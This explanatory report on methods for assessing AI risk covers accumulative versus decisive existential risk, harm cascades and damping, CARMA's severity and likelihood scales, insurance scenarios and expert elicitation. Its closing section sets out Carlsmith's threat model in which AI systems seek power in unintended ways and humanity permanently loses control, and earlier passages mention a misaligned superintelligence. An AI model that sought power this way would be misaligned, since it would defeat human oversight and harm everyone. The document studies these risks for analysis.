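The researchers designed the scenarios to create conflict, so the figures don't show how often such failures happen in ordinary use. But they are evidence that the rules a group of agents operates under can matter as much as the agents themselves, so an analyst can't get a group's failure rate by multiplying one agent's failure rate by the number of agents.

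### Slow accumulation and existential risk

The most far-reaching claim about spreading harm is that many modest harms could together destroy civilisation. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh develops it in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*. She calls this slow route to collapse, described earlier, the accumulative hypothesis. She contrasts it with the decisive hypothesis, in which an abrupt event, typically the actions of a misaligned superintelligence, causes existential catastrophe.

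Kasirzadeh sees three differences between the pathways:

| | Decisive | Accumulative |
|---|---|---|
| Source | One superintelligent system | Many AI systems, each causing local disruption |
| Spread | Quickly, through almost every part of society | Along particular routes, between clusters of connected institutions |
| Development | Rapid growth in one direction, with nothing to hold it back | Gradual loss of society's ability to correct itself |

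Her illustration is set in 2040. AI-generated propaganda has made public debate nearly impossible, hackers break into household devices, governments watch their citizens, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts the power on three continents. Markets crash, people no longer believe official information, governments can't cooperate, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

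The cascade formula can illustrate the mechanism. Suppose years of disruption raise society's R from 0.5 to 0.95. Little seems to happen during those years, because shocks are rare and each one ends. But a shock that would once have led to two failures on average now leads to 20. If R rises above 1, the cascade may not end on its own.

Kasirzadeh discusses the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without humanity dying out or losing its future. She replies that the modern world is far more tightly connected, and points to how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies everywhere. This is a good argument that a collapse could spread widely, but a weaker one that it would be permanent, since most economies recovered from the pandemic, partly because other countries could send vaccines and supplies.

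Critics might also say the hypothesis is too complex to be useful, because nobody can track how thousands of small disruptions interact. Kasirzadeh considers the complexity a strength because it reflects how the world works and gives people a reason to monitor warning signs across sectors, much as financial regulators watch for risks to the whole banking system. But she leaves the values of the critical thresholds to later work. Until someone specifies what to measure and what level would be dangerous, almost any bad news could count as evidence for the hypothesis.

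The shock in the 2040 story is also too large to illustrate Kasirzadeh's argument that a modest one could be enough once society is fragile. A simultaneous attack on the power grids of three continents would be a disaster even for a healthy society. A better example would start with an event that people today survive easily, such as a two-day power cut in one country, and show which weakened institution fails to contain it.

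If both kinds of pathway are possible, they call for different precautions. Kasirzadeh recommends central control of the most advanced AI development to address decisive risks and, for accumulative risks, a network of bodies that monitor their own sectors and share data.

### What stops a chain

Harm grows in all the calculations so far, and under most of the propagation operators. Wisakanto and colleagues acknowledge that risks sometimes diffuse as they pass through society, but their list contains no operator for this. The only entry about correcting a problem, realignment, describes a correction that creates a new problem. An assessor who follows the list will therefore tend to find reasons to raise an estimate but few to lower it.

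Damping is anything that makes a harm smaller or stops it from spreading. Suppose a chain has five steps after the initial fault, and at each step there is a 20% chance that somebody notices the harm and stops it. The harm then has a 0.8⁵, or about 33%, chance of getting through all five steps, so a model that leaves these people out overstates the risk by a factor of about three.

Redundancy can have an even greater effect on a cascade. If regional hospitals keep enough spare beds to cut R by a third, from 0.9 to 0.6, the expected number of overwhelmed departments falls by three-quarters, from 10 to 2.5.

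People also adapt, as Ezaki and colleagues found when they repeated their road experiment with 24 mixed groups of humans and AI agents. As the share of agents grew, more of the people took the road that the agents avoided. With 15 agents and five people, the agents' journeys averaged 80 minutes and the people's averaged 44. Total travel time was lower than in agent-only groups, but the agents' users would have accounted for most of it.

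Competition can break up agreement among similar models. In the simulated freight market of *When Shippers Become Algorithms*, AI agents acting for shippers agreed strongly on the first day. Whether they kept agreeing depended on the market's institutions, because prices, capacities and ratings responded to what the agents did. In the triage example, hospitals could switch to a rival vendor, although those that have cut their triage staff may be unable to wait for the new system. Competition can also make matters worse if every vendor saves money by building on the same language model.

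Analysts should compare how quickly a harm spreads with how quickly people can contain it. CrowdStrike withdrew its faulty update after 78 minutes, but by then millions of computers had installed it, and technicians had to restart many of them by hand. If the triage vendor can update all 200 hospitals overnight, a safety committee that meets once a month won't slow the spread.

Analysts can overstate damping too. The estimate that delay kills one in 50 misranked patients already accounts for those whom doctors rescue at the last moment, so subtracting these rescues again would understate the risk. Some forms of damping also fail when people need them most. Spare beds fill up during a cascade, so R rises as the cascade continues, and in a flu epidemic the neighbouring hospitals may have no spare beds from the start.

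When staff are good at correcting a system's errors, the underlying fault can go unfixed. Suppose a triage model ranks septic patients too low, and experienced nurses quietly move them up the queue. Few patients die and the vendor hears no complaints, so the fault stays in the model. The hospital doesn't discover how much it depended on those nurses until they retire.

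## Describing and measuring harm to individuals, society and the biosphere

The triage example has so far measured harm almost entirely in deaths. But a faulty queue also leaves some survivors disabled, costs hospitals money and may make people afraid of emergency departments. The analyst has to decide which of these harms to include and how to compare them.

CARMA's taxonomy has six impact domains for individuals, six for society and six for the biosphere:

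| Group | Some of its impact domains | What analysts can count | What is harder to count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals | Bodies, minds, income and opportunities, privacy, autonomy | Deaths, injuries, lost wages, leaked records | Fear, humiliation, loss of control over one's own decisions |
| Society | Infrastructure and institutions, shared knowledge, governance, social cohesion | Hours without power, cancelled operations, repair costs | Trust, the quality of public debate |
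| Biosphere | Biodiversity, ecosystem processes, use of resources, ecological thresholds | Tonnes of carbon dioxide (CO2), litres of water, hectares of forest, numbers of species | How close an ecosystem is to collapse |

Analysts must choose a unit even for harms that can be counted. If 25 patients each die eight years early, they lose 200 years of life in total. If twenty-five 20-year-olds each die 60 years early, they lose 1,500. The two cases are equally bad if analysts count deaths, but the second is 7.5 times as bad if they count years of life lost.

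Analysts commonly measure infrastructure failures by multiplying the number of homes affected by the hours without service. A one-hour power cut in 10,000 homes and a 100-hour cut in 100 homes both come to 10,000 home-hours, but only the longer cut spoils food and drains the batteries of medical equipment. The number of leaked records can also be a poor measure of privacy harm, since a million leaked email addresses may do less damage than one medical record that reaches an employer.

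Analysts often measure trust with surveys, but a fall in trust is not always a harm. Patients are right to stop trusting a model that ranks them wrongly. They are harmed if they also stop going to the doctor, so it is usually better to measure changes in behaviour than changes in trust.

In the biosphere, a count of species can miss damage to what those species do. In the earlier example of the farming microbe, a species survey would show native organisms disappearing, but analysts would have to measure how fast nutrients move through the soil to detect the damage to the nutrient cycle.

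### The six severity levels

CARMA's scale runs from level 1, "marginal but non-trivial", to level 6, "globally catastrophic". Wisakanto and colleagues built it from the Fibonacci sequence, in which each number is the sum of the two before it. Level 1 ends at 21 deaths, and the upper end of each later level is the previous one multiplied by the next Fibonacci number:

- Level 1: 21
- Level 2: 21 × 34 = 714
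- Level 3: 714 × 55 = 39,270
- Level 4: 39,270 × 89 = 3,495,030
- Level 5: 3,495,030 × 144 = 503,284,320

The next product would be about 117 billion, far more than the world's population, so level 6 has no upper limit in practice. Wisakanto and colleagues round these figures, use each one as the start of the next level, and then translate the deaths into other kinds of harm. Their published table includes these values:

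| Level | Deaths | Damage | Unemployed for a year or more | An example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Marginal but non-trivial | 1+ | $10 million+ | 300+ | A bad multi-car crash |
| 2. Tragic | 20+ | $200 million+ | 6,000+ | A plane crash |
| 3. Severe | 700+ | $7 billion+ | 200,000+ | Hurricane Katrina |
| 4. Devastating | 40,000+ | $40 billion+ | 12 million+ | The Iraq War |
| 5. Extreme | 3.5 million+ | $35 trillion+ | 15,000+ | The Second World War |
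| 6. Globally catastrophic | 500 million+ | $400 trillion+ | Most humans cannot earn enough to live | A third world war |

Four more rows describe geopolitical effects, economic damage, environmental damage and social disruption in words. Environmental damage, for example, ranges from the loss of 1,000 acres of old-growth forest at level 1 to the collapse of the global ecosystem at level 6.

The levels widen quickly because Wisakanto and colleagues expect harm from AI to cascade through society. This makes the scale least precise for the most severe harms. Level 5 covers a more than 140-fold range of deaths, compared with 35-fold for level 2, so a disaster that kills four million people gets the same rating as one that kills 400 million.

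Some of the published figures look like mistakes. The damage threshold is $10 million per death at levels 1, 2, 3 and 5, but only $1 million per death at level 4. The usual rate would make the level 4 threshold $400 billion instead of $40 billion. The table's use of Hurricane Katrina as an example of level 3 suggests that the higher figure was intended, because Katrina killed more than 1,000 people and caused about $125 billion of damage, which is above the printed level 4 threshold. The level 6 threshold is also lower than the usual rate would give, which may be because that rate would produce $5,000 trillion, far more than all the wealth in the world.

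The unemployment row has a clearer fault. Its thresholds rise from 300 people to 12 million over the first four levels, then fall to 15,000 at level 5. Under these thresholds, a company that put 15,000 people out of work would have caused harm at both level 2 and level 5. The earlier levels use a ratio of about 300 unemployed people per death, which would put the level 5 threshold at roughly a billion. Until someone corrects the table, assessors should treat the death row as the most reliable one.

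### Deaths in the triage example

The earlier estimate of 20 deaths a year counted only patients with sepsis. Suppose the same fault makes the model rank older patients with other serious infections, such as pneumonia, too low when they have no fever. This brings the number of affected patients to 10,000 a year, including the 1,000 with sepsis. Staff rescue half of them in time, and the delay kills 2% of the rest:

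10,000 × 0.5 × 0.02 = 100 deaths a year

If hospitals find the fault within a week, about two patients die. If they take three months, about 25 die. On CARMA's scale, the short episode is at level 1 and the long one is just inside level 2. The event tree gave these outcomes yearly probabilities of 0.018 and 0.012, so the expected harm is:

0.018 × 1.9 + 0.012 × 25 ≈ 0.33 deaths a year

That is about one death every three years, five times the figure for sepsis alone. The average doesn't fit on the severity scale, which starts at one death and describes events that could happen. Wisakanto and colleagues let assessors give one scenario several ratings, each with its own likelihood level (a broad band of probability). An assessor should record the two outcomes separately, because the average would hide the possibility of 25 deaths.

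A result close to a threshold needs careful interpretation. At 100 deaths a year, the fault causes its twentieth death after 73 days. The episode would be at level 1 if hospitals found the fault after ten weeks and at level 2 if they found it a week later, a difference of about two deaths.

The table also has no row for injuries. Suppose 100 survivors of the three-month fault lose a limb or need lifelong dialysis. An assessor who considers such an injury a tenth as bad as a death would add the equivalent of ten deaths, for a total of 35. One who considers it half as bad would add 50, for a total of 75. Both totals are at level 2. An advantage of such broad bands is that assessors can disagree about the injuries and still agree on the rating.

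### What one scale treats as equal

Anyone who uses the table accepts its moral judgements. At level 1, one death counts the same as $10 million of damage, 300 people out of work for a year, or 1,000 acres of lost forest. Level 4 includes both Brexit and the Iraq War. Many people would reject at least one of these comparisons, and the table contains no argument for them.

US government agencies value preventing one death at roughly $10 million when they decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost. This value is based on what people would pay to reduce small risks. If 100,000 people would each pay $100 to avoid a one in 100,000 chance of dying, they would together pay $10 million to prevent one death on average. But the amount people would pay depends on how much money they have, so an analyst who used local figures would give a lower value to lives in poor countries.

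Other scales equate deaths with financial losses at very different rates. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey in which experts rated 24 kinds of AI risk, gives more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses as examples of catastrophic harm. That works out at $100,000 per death, a hundredth of CARMA's usual rate.

In the survey's main result, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm within five years if current trends continue. A million deaths would count as catastrophic, but so would a financial loss smaller than Hurricane Katrina's, so the result is weaker evidence of mass death than the word "catastrophic" suggests.

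Courts also put a monetary value on harm. EconoFact describes a 2025 case in which a Florida jury found Tesla partly responsible for a fatal crash involving its driver-assistance software and awarded the victims more than $240 million. Most of that sum was meant to punish the company, so the total isn't an estimate of what the victims lost.

An analyst can avoid some of these disputes by reporting deaths, financial losses and environmental damage separately. If a decision requires a single number, the analyst can convert the harms to dollars at several different rates. A safeguard that ranks first whether a death is valued at $1 million or $10 million is a safer choice than one that ranks first only at a particular value.

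### From data centres to the climate

In Chin's environmental pathway, growing demand for AI leads to more energy-intensive data centres, which harm the environment if they run on carbon-intensive power. Chin's other hazards mostly come from what AI models can do, but this one would exist even if the models were harmless. The harm builds up over time rather than coming from a single event, and it falls partly on people who have nothing to do with AI.

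Chin compares this with the damage that chlorofluorocarbons, chemicals used in refrigerators and air conditioners, did to the ozone layer. Scientists proposed the link in 1974, and an international agreement to phase out the chemicals took effect in 1989. The comparison works well for showing who is harmed, since people without refrigerators also got skin cancer. It works less well for the remedy. A small family of chemicals did most of the damage to the ozone layer, whereas data centres account for about 0.5% of the CO2 from burning fuel, according to *AI and climate change* by the International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments, so closing all of them would leave almost all of those emissions in place.

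Chin gives no probabilities or severities, but an analyst can put rough numbers on each link.

The IEA's *Key Questions on Energy and AI* (2026) puts data centres' electricity use at 485 terawatt-hours (TWh) in 2025 and projects 950 TWh, about 3% of world demand, in 2030. The agency raised the projection to about 1,000 TWh in its November outlook. These totals include non-AI work, such as storing email. Use by centres that focus on AI is growing faster, and the April report projects that it will triple by 2030.

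The energy needed for a given AI task has fallen at least tenfold each year, but some newer uses, such as video generation and AI agents, can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a simple text answer. If energy per task falls to a tenth while three times as many people each run five times as many tasks, total use still rises by half (3 × 5 / 10 = 1.5). A small error in any of these numbers, repeated over several years, makes a large difference to the forecast.

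The emissions from data centres' electricity use depend on the source of the power. At 0.4 kg of CO2 per kilowatt-hour, 950 TWh would produce 380 million tonnes, and at 0.2 kg it would produce 190 million. The Star's *AI surge to double data centre electricity demand by 2030* (2025) reported that coal supplied about 30% of data centres' energy in 2025, and that the IEA projected emissions of 300 million tonnes a year by 2035, up from 180 million. A year later, the agency's projection for 2035 was about 350 million tonnes, according to Eco-Business' *AI’s energy appetite is outpacing deployment of AI-based climate solutions*.

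**From emissions to warming.** The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change estimated in 2021 that every trillion tonnes of CO2 warms the planet by about 0.45°C, with a likely range of 0.27°C to 0.63°C. Ten years of emissions at 350 million tonnes a year would come to 3.5 billion tonnes:

0.0035 trillion tonnes × 0.45°C ≈ 0.0016°C

The likely range is 0.0009°C to 0.0022°C. By comparison, Evans (2026) reports in an article on the IEA's November outlook that the world is on course for at least 2.4°C of warming this century.

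In 2023, the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that a tonne of CO2 causes $120 to $340 of damage, depending on how much weight analysts give to harm in the distant future. At those values, emitting 350 million tonnes in a year would cause $42 billion to $119 billion of damage. Choosing that weight is partly a moral decision, because most of the people who would suffer the later damage are not yet alive.

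Data centres therefore add very little to global warming, but the total harm from warming is so enormous that even a small share of it can be large. On CARMA's scale as printed, the harm from one year of these emissions would be at level 4. If the printed threshold should instead be $400 billion, the harm would be at level 3.

Water needs a separate estimate because its effects are local. A tonne of CO2 does the same damage wherever a power station releases it, but using a litre of water does much more harm in a dry region. Eco-Business reports that people in Johor, a Malaysian state with many data centres, protested in February 2026 about the water that AI facilities use. An analyst could learn almost nothing from a global total about whether Johor has enough water.

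#### Reductions that AI could bring

AI can also reduce emissions. The IEA's examples include finding methane leaks from satellite images, choosing better routes for vehicles, and controlling heating and cooling in buildings, which can save around 10% of the energy used. If existing applications came into wide use, they could cut emissions by 1,400 million tonnes in 2035. A quarter of that cut would offset the 350 million tonnes projected for data centres.

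But the agency sees no momentum towards such wide use. Companies may lack the data or skills, and some savings could cause new emissions, for instance if self-driving cars draw people away from public transport. An article in the energy publication RiEnergia says it is overstated both to fear that AI will supercharge climate change and to hope that it will solve the problem.

The savings need a separate pathway with its own probabilities, because companies are already building the data centres, while most of the savings depend on decisions that nobody has made yet. Subtracting 1,400 million tonnes of savings from 350 million tonnes of emissions and reporting a benefit would therefore be a mistake. If there were a 10% chance of the full savings and otherwise none, the expected reduction would be 140 million tonnes, less than half of the projected emissions.

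### Intangible harms and double counting

*Adding structure to AI Harm*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, separates tangible harms, such as injuries, from intangible ones. Analysts can grade intangible harms by describing each level in words, as the Australian Digital Transformation Agency's *Appendix* does for AI systems that reinforce stereotypes. In the mildest case, people quickly notice and correct the problem, while a much more serious case causes public outcry and damages relations between communities and the government.

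Such descriptions are easy to use, but they partly measure the public's reaction. Suppose a triage model gives women with chest pain too low a priority for years because it classifies their symptoms as anxiety. If nobody notices, there is no outcry, and an assessor could give a serious harm a low grade.

Analysts can also trace an intangible harm to its consequences. For harms such as lost trust, Wisakanto and colleagues suggest structured expert judgement, including Fermi estimates, which are rough calculations from a few guessed quantities. The earlier estimate that fear of emergency departments would cause 20 deaths was a Fermi estimate.

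Not every harm can be measured in numbers. If a vendor's employees read patients' records out of curiosity, they wrong those patients even if nothing else happens. An assessment should describe such harms in words, because leaving them out would in effect value them at zero.

Following consequences also makes it easy to count a harm twice. An analyst who rates the loss of trust as a harm and then adds the 20 deaths has counted at least part of the same harm twice. Compensation causes a similar problem. If a hospital pays a bereaved family $1 million, the money moves from the hospital to the family, so society hasn't lost another $1 million on top of the death.

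Public statistics on AI harm can mislead. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker* uses a language model to rate reported incidents in 13 categories of harm. One incident can appear in several categories, so adding the categories together would count some incidents more than once. The tracker also misses harms that build up across many events, such as job losses, because it rates each incident separately.

Analysts can prevent double counting by using only the worst harm in each scenario. In MIT FutureTech's *Severity likelihood heatmap*, experts had to choose the highest severity level when several types of harm were possible. But this rule can understate the total. Suppose an accident kills 18 people, does $180 million of damage and puts 5,400 people out of work for a year. Each harm alone falls just short of level 2 on CARMA's scale. Each is also equivalent to 18 deaths on that scale, so together they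 equal 54 deaths, which is well inside level 2. An analyst who has checked that the harms don't overlap should add them.

### Who bears the harm and who benefits

Two harms of the same size can fall on different people. A bank that loses $10 million may be barely affected, but 10,000 poor families that lose $1,000 each may be unable to pay their rent. CARMA's scale puts both at level 1. In the triage example, almost all the deaths are among older patients, while the savings from cutting triage staff go to the hospitals. The analyst can show these differences by listing the harms to each group separately.

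The people at risk from AI are often not the people who could reduce that risk. The experts surveyed in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* considered AI users and others affected by AI the most vulnerable, but placed most of the responsibility on developers of general-purpose AI, governments, regulators and standards bodies.

Analysts disagree about whether a risk model should include benefits. Suppose the triage model saves ten lives a year by getting heart attack patients to a doctor sooner. A health minister deciding whether to keep it would want to compare those ten lives with the expected 0.33 deaths. A risk model that included only harm would make withdrawing the triage model look right, even though more people would die without it. Wisakanto and colleagues expect policymakers to use risk estimates for this kind of trade-off.

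Benefits matter much less when the decision is whether to fix the fault. The model would still save the same ten heart patients after the vendor corrected its treatment of infections, so their survival is no reason to accept the deaths the fault causes. A single net figure of almost ten lives saved could hide a problem that is cheap to fix. It would also hide that one group of patients gains while another loses.

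It therefore makes sense to estimate benefits but keep them in a separate column. SCSP's *Appendix 1 harm benefit category tables* has this layout, with examples of harms and benefits in each category, and lets users choose the weights. A company should have to choose its weights before seeing the results, because otherwise it can make almost any system look acceptable.

### Pricing disasters that have not happened

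Insurers usually estimate losses from past events, which is impossible for a disaster that has never occurred. Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit (2026), in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, propose borrowing a method the US government uses to estimate losses from terrorism. After the attacks of September 2001, Congress created a programme in which the government shares the cost of extreme terrorist attacks with insurers. Each year, the Treasury describes an imaginary attack in detail and asks insurers how much it would cost. All but the smallest insurers have been required to answer since 2017, and at least 90% respond.

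In the 2026 scenario, terrorists blow up a hijacked cargo plane over several data centres in Virginia while others use malware to attack a large cloud provider. The Treasury gives insurers the exact location and a recovery time to assume for cloud services. Each insurer then works out its losses, including property damage and disability claims, and how much the government would have to pay. In one modelled attack on nuclear power plants, total losses exceeded $240 billion. The whole programme costs $4 million to $7 million a year.

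Carpenter and colleagues want a similar exercise for AI disasters. Insurers already know how to price the damage from a cyberattack or an epidemic, and much of that damage would be the same whether or not AI was involved. The scenarios could also help officials think of countermeasures, even if the loss estimates were poor.

One objection to insuring against AI disasters is that, unlike an explosion at a known address, they could be global and set off further disasters. Carpenter and colleagues reply that terrorism also seemed uninsurable in the autumn of 2001, and that the only way to find out is to try. A trial seems worthwhile at this price. But the success of terrorism insurance shows that a market can develop with government support, not that the loss estimates are accurate.

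Carpenter and colleagues also expect underwriting to reduce the weight given to the least plausible catastrophes. This is doubtful, because the Treasury chooses the scenario and insurers estimate only what it would cost. An analyst could use their estimates for the severity in a pathway model, but would still need to find the probability elsewhere.

The totals would also leave out uninsured harm. If the triage model failed, insurers could estimate the claims from bereaved families, but probably not the deaths of people who were too frightened to go to hospital. They would also leave out damage to an ecosystem that nobody owns. Insurers have begun to pull back from AI risks, according to *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington think tank CSIS. An insurer whose policies exclude AI could correctly answer that a terrible disaster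 would cost it nothing, so the government would have to ask about total losses as well as insured ones.

The think tank's first recommendation is a federal database of AI incidents, modelled on the one for aviation safety, to show how often losses occur and how large they are. The database would help most with frequent, smaller harms, while hypothetical scenarios are more useful for rare, very large ones.

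Trout (2024) had earlier suggested that a government agency estimate how bad various AI disasters would be and use those estimates to set a fee that developers would pay each time they train a very large model. Developers would then have a strong reason to look for errors in the agency's estimates, though mainly for errors that made the fee too high.

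## Estimating how likely each step is

After judging how bad an outcome would be, the analyst has to estimate how likely it is. Few people could say how likely a triage model is to kill 25 patients next year. But the vendor's engineers may know how often their tests miss a fault, and a hospital's safety officer may know how quickly staff would notice one. Wisakanto and colleagues therefore have assessors estimate a chain one step at a time and combine the results. Their simplified example for misuse is:

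P(harmful scenario) = P(capability exists) × P(someone misuses it, given that it exists) × P(harm occurs, given the misuse)

As in the event tree, each probability after the first is conditional, meaning it applies only when the earlier steps have happened.

Conditional estimates are hard because the analyst has to imagine how the earlier steps came about. If a hacker has got through a hospital's firewall, the hacker is probably skilled or the hospital's security is probably poor. Either would make the next step easier too, so an estimate based on an average hacker and an average hospital would be too low.

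### Counting the opportunities

A probability also needs a unit, such as one update, one attack or one year. The event tree used a 10% chance each year that the vendor's developers release a faulty update for testing. If the vendor made four updates a year, each with a 2.6% chance of a serious fault, the earlier formula for repeated risks would give that 10%. If it made monthly updates with the same risk per update, the yearly chance would be 27%.

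The number of attempts matters most when each one is unlikely to succeed. Suppose a forged referral note has a 1 in 5,000 chance of fooling the triage model, and an extortionist uses software to send 2,500 of them in a year. The chance that at least one works is about 39%.

That calculation assumes that each note succeeds or fails independently of the others. But the 1 in 5,000 might instead reflect the analyst's doubt about whether the trick works at all. In that case, the notes will either all fail or all succeed, and the chance that any of them works stays at 1 in 5,000 however many the extortionist sends. An analyst should therefore write down which kind of uncertainty a small probability describes before multiplying it.

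### The likelihood levels

CARMA's assessors choose a likelihood level for each outcome, and each level from 1 to 8 is a factor of ten wide:

| Level | Chance within the assessment period | Something about as likely |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 in 10 or more | Rolling a six |
| 7 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | A professional basketball player making 14 free throws in a row |
| 6 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | Seven heads in a row |
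| 5 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | A natural pregnancy with triplets |
| 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | A random person having albinism |
| 3 | 1 in a million to 1 in 100,000 | A royal flush on the first deal in poker |
| 2 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in a million | Twenty heads in a row |
| 1 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million | A dinosaur-killing asteroid hitting Earth in a given year |
| 0 | Less than 1 in a trillion | A perpetual motion machine |

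The likelihood scale has no level for chances between 1 in 100 million and 1 in a trillion, such as the chance of winning the jackpot in Powerball, an American lottery (about 1 in 292 million). The gap matters because CARMA's workbook converts severity and likelihood into a single risk level from 0 to 9. A globally catastrophic outcome gets a risk level of 6 at likelihood level 1 but 0 at likelihood level 0. Until someone corrects the table, rounding up to likelihood level 1 is the safer choice.

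Assessors are supposed to compare their estimates with the examples, but several published examples are at the wrong level. Wisakanto and colleagues put seven heads in a row at level 7, although its chance is 1 in 128. They put rolling a double six three times in a row at level 6, but its chance of 1 in 46,656 belongs at level 4. They also reverse two poker hands, putting a straight flush at level 5 and the more likely four of a kind at level 4.

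Both harmful outcomes in the triage event tree are at level 7, with yearly probabilities of 1.8% for quick discovery and 1.2% for slow discovery. Slow discovery is near the bottom of that level, and if the tests missed 20% of faults instead of 30%, its probability would fall to 0.8%, which is level 6. Measured over ten years instead of one, both outcomes would be at level 8, so assessors have to use the same period for every scenario they compare.

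### How uncertainty combines

Multiplying the probabilities of steps also multiplies their uncertainty. If two steps are each at level 7, their combined probability could be anywhere from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100, which covers levels 5 and 6.

Suppose a chain has four steps, and the analyst knows only that each has a probability between 3% and 30%. The probability of the whole chain is then between about 1 in 1.2 million, if all four are at the bottom of the range, and about 1 in 120, if all four are at the top. The upper figure is 10,000 times the lower one because the tenfold range at each step multiplies across the four steps.

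These extremes are unlikely if the errors are independent, because an estimate that is too high often partly cancels one that is too low. Suppose each probability is spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, so that it is as likely to lie between 3% and 6% as between 15% and 30%. Then 90% of the results lie between about 1 in 110,000 and 1 in 1,400, a factor of about 80.

Errors often have a common source, though. An analyst may be too pessimistic about every step, or may rely on the same misleading test throughout. If all four errors are perfectly correlated, they don't cancel out, and the top of the 90% range is about 4,000 times the bottom. The average probability also rises, from about 1 in 5,300 to about 1 in 1,100. Assigning different steps to different people can reduce this problem, but only if they don't all rely on the same evidence.

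### Asking experts

Analysts can estimate how likely some steps are by counting, for instance how often nurses overrule a ranking. For other steps, they have to ask experts. In an open discussion, experts may follow whoever is most senior or speaks first. The Delphi method is meant to prevent this by having experts answer separately and anonymously, read one another's reasons, and answer again. SaferAI has used this method in its work on cyberattacks. The MIT survey *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* used it in three rounds, and 214 of its 272 experts completed all three.

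Exchanging reasons is useful partly because some disagreements are misunderstandings. Suppose four experts estimate the chance that hospitals take three months to find a fault that the vendor's tests missed. They answer 0.1, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.9. The expert who answered 0.1 then learns that many departments have stopped double-checking the queue. The one who answered 0.9 had been thinking of a single hospital, but staff at any of the 200 could report the fault. In the second round, they answer 0.3, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.5.

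The answers are now closer together, but they could all be wrong. Calibration questions, to which the organiser already knows the answers, offer a partial check. For example, the organiser might ask each expert 20 such questions and request a range for each that has a 90% chance of containing the true figure. About 18 of the ranges should contain the true figure. If only 11 do, the expert is overconfident, and the organiser can ask for wider ranges or give that expert's estimates less weight.

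Experts who reviewed CARMA's framework asked for calibration exercises of this kind before each assessment. The exercises would probably help most with ordinary steps, because an expert who is well calibrated on hospital statistics may still be badly wrong about an event that has never happened. Wisakanto and colleagues also acknowledge that people find it hard to distinguish between very small probabilities.

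The organiser may also need to combine the answers into one number. If three experts say 20%, 2% and 0.2%, the result depends heavily on the method:

| Method | Result | How it treats disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 2% | It makes no difference how extreme the outer answers are |
| Geometric mean of the odds | 2.1% | Answers ten times too high and ten times too low roughly cancel |
| Mean | 7.4% | The highest answer has the most influence |
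| Highest answer | 20% | One expert decides the result |

The mean of the experts' estimates is the right choice for calculating expected harm if each expert is equally likely to be right, but the median is less affected by a careless answer.

### Keeping the highest estimate

When CARMA's teams produce widely different estimates, they compare assumptions and revise, then keep the highest estimate that someone can still justify, even if they don't all agree on it. Wisakanto and colleagues chose this rule to avoid underestimating risks. The assessor with the highest figure may be the only one who has noticed a particular route to harm, and averaging would give that insight less weight.

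However, the rule turns ordinary disagreement into a higher estimate. Suppose assessors are typically wrong by a factor of three, and are as likely to be too low as too high. The highest of five estimates will typically be about 3.6 times too high, and the highest of ten about 5.4 times too high. A system could therefore look more dangerous just because a larger team assessed it. If a team of five applied the rule separately to each of four steps and multiplied the results, the combined estimate would typically be about 170 times too high (3.6⁴).

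Requiring a justification limits the bias but doesn't remove it, since a thoughtful person can usually defend a figure a few times higher than a colleague's. CARMA's levels are broad, so the higher figure sometimes leaves the level unchanged. In the Delphi example, using 0.5 for slow discovery instead of 0.4 raises the yearly probability from 1.2% to 1.5%, which is still level 7. A team could also record the median next to the highest estimate, so that readers can see how much the rule raised the figure.

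### The dispute over long chains

Some critics think that multiplying many steps tends to produce estimates that are too low. Much of the argument concerns Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, the source of the 5% estimate described earlier. Carlsmith gave the six claims these conditional probabilities:

| Claim | Probability |
|---|---|
| By 2070, it is possible and affordable to build AI systems that plan, understand how power works, and outperform the best humans at important tasks | 65% |
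| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| It is much harder to build systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than systems that would, but still look attractive to use | 40% |
| Some systems do seek power in this way, causing more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| The problem grows until almost all of humanity permanently loses power | 40% |
| This loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

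Multiplying Carlsmith's probabilities for each step gives about 5.1%. He described the numbers as unstable and found that more optimistic or pessimistic inputs gave results from about 1% to about 40%. By May 2022, his overall estimate had risen to more than 10%.

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky named this objection the "multiple-stage fallacy". *Multiple Stage Fallacy* illustrates it with Donald Trump's first campaign. In 2015, the forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages that Trump would have to pass to win the Republican nomination and gave him about a 50% chance at each, or 1 in 64 overall. By late March 2016, Trump had passed four stages. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, but prediction markets gave Trump 75%.

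A low initial estimate may still have been reasonable. The mistake was to treat the last two stages as no easier for a candidate who had already passed the first four. Similarly, someone estimating Carlsmith's fifth claim has to imagine a world in which people have already failed to prevent AI systems from doing $1 trillion of damage.

A second criticism, raised earlier about very fine steps, is that people avoid extreme probabilities, so each extra step lowers the total probability. *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (Kaufman, 2016) quotes Yudkowsky's warning that this tempts sceptics to add stages. Yudkowsky's example was Kaufman's own estimate of whether cryonics, the freezing of bodies for later revival, would work. Critics also note that a conclusion can be true even if one of the listed steps never happens.

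Carlsmith accepts the last point and treats his figure as a lower bound on the risk from power-seeking AI. A catastrophe could occur without strong incentives if, for example, someone built such a system out of curiosity. He would add a percentage point or two for these other routes.

Carlsmith's main reply to the other criticisms is that using fewer steps can also mislead, by hiding how many things have to go wrong. Some outcomes require many conditions, and a bias in one method doesn't prove that another is better. He also tried a version with three claims, to which he gave 65%, 35% and 20%. The product was again about 5%. But this is a weak test, as he partly concedes, because he already had the six-claim version in mind and was trying to keep his answers consistent.

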